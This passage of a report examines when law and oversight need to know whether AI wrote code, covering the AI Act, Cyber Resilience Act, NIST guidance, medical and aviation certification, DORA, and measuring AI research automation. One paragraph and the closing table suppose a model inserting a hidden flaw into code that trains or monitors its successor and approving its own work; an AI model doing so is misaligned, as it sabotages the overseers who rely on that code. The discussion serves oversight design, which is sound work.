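The Article 50(2) duty to mark AI output has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and a breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act, also postponed the rules for many high-risk systems. These dates don't affect developers who submit AI-written code. Article 50(2) binds the company that provides the AI tool, so it would not require contributors to label their changes even without the exception for code.

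### What security law checks instead

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must assess a product's security risks and give it security appropriate to those risks. They may not release it with known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit. Since 11 September 2026 they have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. Most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

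These duties depend on the product's risk. Suppose the maker of a smart door lock changes how the lock recognises its owner's phone. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), an update can count as a "substantial modification" if it changes the product's purpose or significantly alters its security risks. If it does count, the maker must assess the affected parts again, whether an agent or an engineer wrote the update. If an agent corrects a spelling mistake in the lock's menu, the maker has no such duty. Sonar's *Does the CRA apply to AI-generated code?* reaches the same conclusion about authorship, though Sonar sells tools that check code and so has an interest in companies verifying every change.

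The Act also assigns responsibility for open-source software regardless of who wrote each part. According to Orrick, the Commission's July 2026 guidance makes the people or organisations that publish the software and control its releases responsible, not contributors who only supply code. A manufacturer that builds an open-source component into its product must exercise due diligence over that component. The manufacturer could ask whether AI wrote it, but would learn more about the product's security from testing.

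American guidance is more explicit. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) recommendations for organisations that develop AI models. These recommendations "do not distinguish between human-written and AI-generated source code", because NIST assumes that developers should check all code for vulnerabilities before using it. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft for all kinds of software, takes a similar approach, focusing on outcomes and leaving the choice of tools to each organisation.

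NIST's assumption describes what organisations should do, but many don't manage it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by people fell as the total rose. A team that can't check everything has to choose what to check first, and an agent's known weaknesses might be relevant to that choice. NIST's guidance allows a team to use this information but doesn't require it.

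### Medical devices, aircraft and banks

In medicine, AI-written software is easy to confuse with software that contains AI. An agent might write all the code for an insulin pump that has no AI in it. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm summary, describes a discussion paper that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in August 2026. The discussion paper concerns devices that use generative AI, so it would not cover the pump. Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026), a consultancy's guide, addresses AI-written device software and treats FDA clearance as achievable. The main international standard for medical software, IEC 62304, bases the required work on how badly a failure could injure someone.

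Aviation regulators pay closer attention to how a company makes its software. A report for the European and American regulators, EASA and FAA, describes "development assurance" as the common method of certifying aircraft software, which means examining how engineers planned, wrote and tested the code as well as the code itself. A regulator could therefore learn that a model wrote some of the code, particularly if the company wants to rely on the model's output without fully verifying it. In that case, DO-178C would require an assessment of the tool.

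Authorship can also matter for the independent checks that DO-178C requires, because it's doubtful that a second copy of the model that wrote the code would count as independent. The manufacturer has to know enough about authorship to avoid having the same model check its own code, but it doesn't need to label every line.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and insurers to control every change to their computer systems, based on an assessment of risk. They must record, test and approve each change, whether a person or a model wrote it. According to Orrick, the European Commission may publish guidance on how DORA fits with the Cyber Resilience Act. Financial supervisors can ask a bank about its use of AI tools, so a bank may want to keep records of that use even though DORA's rule on changes doesn't depend on them.

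### How much AI research AI performs

Governments have a different reason to ask who wrote the code at companies that develop AI. If AI does more of the work of building new models, progress could become too fast for outsiders to test each model properly, and fewer people inside the company might understand how it was built. A government could use early evidence of this shift to prepare, and a company's safety policy could require stronger safeguards before the work continues.

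Some companies' policies have included thresholds of this kind. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework had two for "AI self-improvement". A model reached the lower one if it helped each researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. One sign that a model had reached the higher one was a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Neither company used AI's share of code as the threshold.

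California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A company could include research automation in such an assessment, but the law doesn't require it to count AI-written code.

A rough total can be enough here because the question concerns the whole company. Suppose a developer merges 120,000 changes in a year, and an auditor checks a random sample of 400 against the tool records. If p is the share in the sample that AI wrote and n is the size of the sample, the usual margin of error is about:

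```
margin = 2 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)
```

If AI wrote 80% of the sampled changes, the auditor can be fairly confident that AI wrote between 76% and 84% of the year's changes, without knowing who wrote the other 119,600. The auditor also doesn't need developers' names, which avoids much of the concern about workplace surveillance.

The formula accounts only for random sampling error, and gaps in the records can cause larger errors. Suppose AI's real share rises from 60% to 80% in a year. If the records miss 10% of AI-written changes in both years, the recorded share rises from 54% to 72%. If they miss 10% in the first year and 30% in the second, it rises only from 54% to 56%. Companies that report a yearly total therefore need to keep the same method, or recalculate earlier years when they change it.

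The share of code written by AI is also only a rough guide to how far a company has automated its research. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and AI makes that part ten times faster. The same work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so research is only about 1.8 times as fast, even if AI writes all the code. People may still choose the experiments and interpret the results. An official checking whether AI is taking over research would also have to ask who makes those decisions and how quickly new models arrive.

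Some kinds of oversight require more than a total. If a company suspects that a model might insert a hidden flaw into the code that trains or monitors its successor, it can apply strict checks to all such code. But it must also keep the model from approving its own work, so it has to know which changes the model wrote. Separate agent accounts can provide this information for changes that agents submit directly.

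### The precision each purpose needs

The table includes the purposes of open-source projects and companies as well as official ones. "Tool records" includes separate accounts for agents.

| Purpose | Precision needed | Which answers can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Register a program with the US Copyright Office | One change, roughly | Labels or tool records |
| Prove in court that a person wrote copied code | One line | Tool records, with saved drafts |
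| Meet the AI Act's marking duty | None for source code | None needed |
| Meet the Cyber Resilience Act or NIST's guidance | None | Risk-based checks |
| Certify aircraft or medical software | Usually none, but the tools used may matter | Risk-based checks, with tool records where checks must be independent |
| Enforce a ban on AI-written code | One change, or one line if small amounts are allowed | Honest labels; tool records only where the organisation controls the tools |
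| Help a reviewer decide what to look for | One change | Labels or tool records; a detector's flag only as a hint |
| Trace repeated faults to one model | One change, with the model's name | Labels in the permanent history, or tool records |
| Keep a model from approving its own code | One change, with the model's name | Tool records |
| Track AI's share of an AI developer's code | A yearly total | Tool records, checked by sample; detectors if their error rates are known |
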